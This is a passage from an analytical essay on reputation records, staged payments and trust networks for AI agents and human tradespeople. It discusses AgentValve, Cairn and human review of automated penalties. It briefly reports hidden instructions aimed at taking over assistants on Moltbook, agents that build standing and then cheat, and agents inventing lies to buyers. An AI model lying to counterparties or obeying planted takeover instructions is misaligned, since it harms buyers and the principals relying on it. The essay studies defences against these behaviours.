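Arranging and checking each stage also takes effort. If that costs $1 per stage, the average total for n stages is n dollars plus an expected loss of 20/n dollars to a cheat. That is $21 for one stage, $9 for four or five, and $12 for ten.

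The work also has to divide neatly. A boiler in pieces is useless, and a plumber who has finished three stages could demand extra for the fourth, knowing that a replacement would charge more to take over. Paying after each stage would protect the householder better but could leave the plumber unpaid for $50 of work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that contracts should protect the supplier as carefully as the customer, for example by compensating the supplier if the customer cancels.

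### How AgentValve limits losses

Staged payments limit what a cheat can take under one name, but a cheat with a thousand names could take a first payment under each. Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentValve, limits the total a cheat can take under all its names. Agents in its network trust particular other agents up to a fixed sum of money. A payment can go through only if one or more chains of these links connect the buyer to the seller with enough unused trust to cover the amount.

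1. The buyer's assistant uses a route-finding program to look for chains that can carry the payment.
2. A program on a blockchain checks them. If they have enough unused trust, it pays the seller and reserves the same amount on every link, so that no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again. The buyer also gets a direct link to the seller, or a larger one, worth the amount of the payment.
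4. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust disappears permanently from every link in the chain.
5. If the buyer says nothing before the deadline, the trust becomes available again but the direct link doesn't grow.

If only two links, worth $10 each, lead from honest agents to a cheat's group, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. The cheat can fill the group with fake agents that trust each other without limit, but any payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of those links. The limit didn't change when Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 fake identities. Two simpler policies, based on the number or value of good ratings, would have allowed 10,000 times as much.

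New sellers can join the network by paying a non-refundable fee for a link of equal value from an agent it trusts from the start. A cheat must therefore pay $10 before honest buyers will risk another $10 in this way.

The limit covers losses at any one moment, not total losses over time. A seller can earn larger links through honest trade and then start cheating. If buyers don't notice a faulty valve before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. A complaint shrinks the links but doesn't return the buyer's money. The guarantee also fails if the agents trusted from the start are dishonest.

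The system can also reject many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions in 2026. Even with long chains allowed, only half of the test payments could go through, and 44 per cent could not succeed under any settings because the links were too weak. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser simulated networks. Malicious buyers could still block others by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass.

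AgentValve also keeps records. Its links reflect who has satisfied whom, and anyone can reconstruct them from the blockchain. That may be acceptable for agents that sell data, but for a human plumber it would amount to a public pooled reputation.

### Where a record still helps

If a householder calls the same plumber every winter, notes from earlier visits are useful and have few drawbacks. They can save the plumber from explaining the same awkward pipe each time. The prospect of more work also gives the plumber a reason to do a good job.

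Records matter more when money can't undo the harm. Suppose careless gas work has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $100 on a $200 job, but if the damage happens, escrow can return only the $200. A licence reduces the danger and insurance pays for some of the damage, but the householder wouldn't learn from either that this plumber left a gas joint leaking last year.

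Some faults appear only after payment is final. For example, a badly sealed pipe may not leak until the following winter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes lowering a supplier's reputation for such a fault even after the dispute period has ended, which would give the supplier a reason to fix it.

A record can also protect an assistant and its principal from abuse, such as harassment or hidden instructions meant to take control of the assistant. Cairn, the shared rating system for agents, gives its lowest score to anything that attempts such a takeover. When Chard and colleagues had a language model rate 14,966 comments by agents on the social network Moltbook, it flagged 18 takeover attempts. Escrow doesn't protect against this abuse because the attacker may not be selling anything.

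### Limits on what the record contains

Limiting an assistant to recording its own dealings would keep out rumours and fake reviews, and a rule against sharing those records by default would keep one household's mistake about a plumber from spreading to others. Together, though, the two rules would greatly weaken deterrence. A plumber who takes $200 deposits and vanishes could cheat 1,000 households once each and collect $200,000 without any of their assistants being warned. If the households pooled their reports and stopped paying after the third, the plumber would get $600.

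Pooling ratings also exposes honest agents to false complaints. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, these complaints did almost no harm while the liars were a minority, but as the liars approached half of the raters, the system wrongly condemned nearly all the honest agents. Sharing records only in narrow cases seems safer than a general pool. Where the law allows it, an assistant could share evidence of serious harm with people who face the same danger, but keep records of late arrivals private.

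Limiting a record to one purpose would keep the plumber from losing a flat because of lateness at work. But it would also exclude some relevant evidence, since a person who cheats customers might cheat tenants too.

The record should describe events instead of character. The plumber can dispute "fifty minutes late on 3 March" and a later reader can weigh it, but neither is possible with "unreliable." A label can also mislead. In the Moltbook study, the agents with the lowest ratings still scored 0.73 out of 1 for good faith but only 0.23 for the quality of their reasoning. Their most common faults were low effort and self-promotion, so it would have been wrong to call them malicious.

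A record of specific events reveals more about a person than a score does, but an assistant has to interpret the record again each time and may fail to find the important events. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn using descriptions of tasks, the right tool or data source was among the top five results 72 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of the time if most reports about it were bad. An assistant should therefore look up a plumber by name before hiring them, and not take it as a good sign if a search for "boiler repair problems" finds nothing.

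### Expiry and uncertainty

An expiry date keeps an old mistake from counting against someone forever, but it also gives cheats another chance. Some agents in Chard and colleagues' simulations worked honestly at first and then began to fail. Cairn detected 95 per cent of them within the simulated period, and those it detected then received little work. As the evidence faded, they got work and failed again, harming new victims each time before they lost their standing.

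*The Agent Economy* instead proposes signed records of misconduct with lasting consequences. For people, it would be fairer to base how long a record lasts on the seriousness of the harm. A record of a late arrival might expire after a year, and one of dangerous gas work after ten. Copies have to expire too. In Cairn, an agent that saves a score and doesn't check again will keep using it after the evidence behind it has faded.

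Showing how much evidence is behind a score keeps one bad job from looking conclusive, but it may also lead cautious assistants to avoid everyone who is new. By default, Cairn's recommendations leave out anything with a confidence below 0.3, so a newcomer with one fresh rating and a confidence of 0.25 doesn't appear.

Strict cut-offs can also stop an assistant from finding out whether its records are right. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified lying agents on a scale where 1 means catching every liar without accusing anyone else. Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It scored only 0.07 when agents refused anyone below a fixed score or confidence level, because the refused agents got no more work and so produced no more evidence. An assistant could avoid this by occasionally giving a plumber with a doubtful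 record a small, low-risk job.

### Seeing, answering and reviewing

A plumber who can see and answer the record can correct its mistakes, but openness may lead to retaliation and help cheats avoid detection. The assistant could catch some mistakes earlier by asking the plumber what happened before it saves a serious complaint, and keeping the answer with it. Asking about minor problems, such as a ten-minute delay, would waste everyone's time.

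A human should review the evidence before a record costs someone much of their income. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, shows how an assistant might request such a review. When an action would break the user's rules, the system queues it with the reason, and the user can approve, reject or change it. By default the request expires after 30 minutes, which may be enough time to check a purchase but is hardly enough to investigate a person. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that automated systems handle routine problems and place temporary holds, so that human experts see only the hardest or most serious cases.

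Review is slow, and it achieves nothing if the reviewer just agrees with the software, as the Amsterdam court found in most of the Uber cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests a much faster response, automatically cancelling an agent's permissions when its reputation suddenly drops. This is reasonable for software that someone can switch back on. But if the same rule applied to a plumber's bookings, anyone who filed enough fake complaints could put the plumber out of work for days.

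### Different limits for humans, companies and agents

The same record can be harmless for software and damaging for a person, so the limits should differ:

| | Human | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the record | The person's own work and decisions | The firm's conduct, even if it changes its trading name | The version now running, with a link to whoever is responsible |
| Sharing | Not by default | Reasonable for verified business conduct | Reasonable for technical faults, without the principal's private data |
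| Expiry | Soon for minor faults | Later, because firms can hide behind staff changes | When the software changes, or as the evidence ages |
| Who answers | The person | The firm's staff | The operator or developer |
| Serious consequences | A human reviews them first | The firm can appeal to a human | Automatic suspension, if it is easy to reverse |

Hood's plan for credit bureaus that score agents fits the last column better than the first. Giving every plumber such a score would break the rule against sharing by default.

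A trust record also has to distinguish an agent from its underlying model. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model running for a particular user with its own memory and tools. Two instances of one model may behave differently, so a seller's badly configured agent shouldn't lower the score of every agent that uses the same model. But if the fault is in the model, a warning about one instance would be too narrow.

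Linking an agent to a responsible person needn't make that person's name public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when necessary, such as for legal action. They compare the link to a car's licence plate. This would still create a store of sensitive data that could leak, and the fear of exposure might discourage whistleblowers from using agents.

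A trust record also has to blame the right party. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that a reliable agent can lose its reputation by faithfully carrying out a malicious instruction. If a seller tells its agent to lie about a valve, the lie should be recorded against the seller. If the agent invents the lie, buyers need a warning about the agent, and the seller should be held responsible for continuing to use it.

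The limits on scoring humans should apply to a plumber who works alone, even though the plumber may formally be a business. They should also apply to a score on the plumber's booking agent if that score falls whenever the plumber is late.
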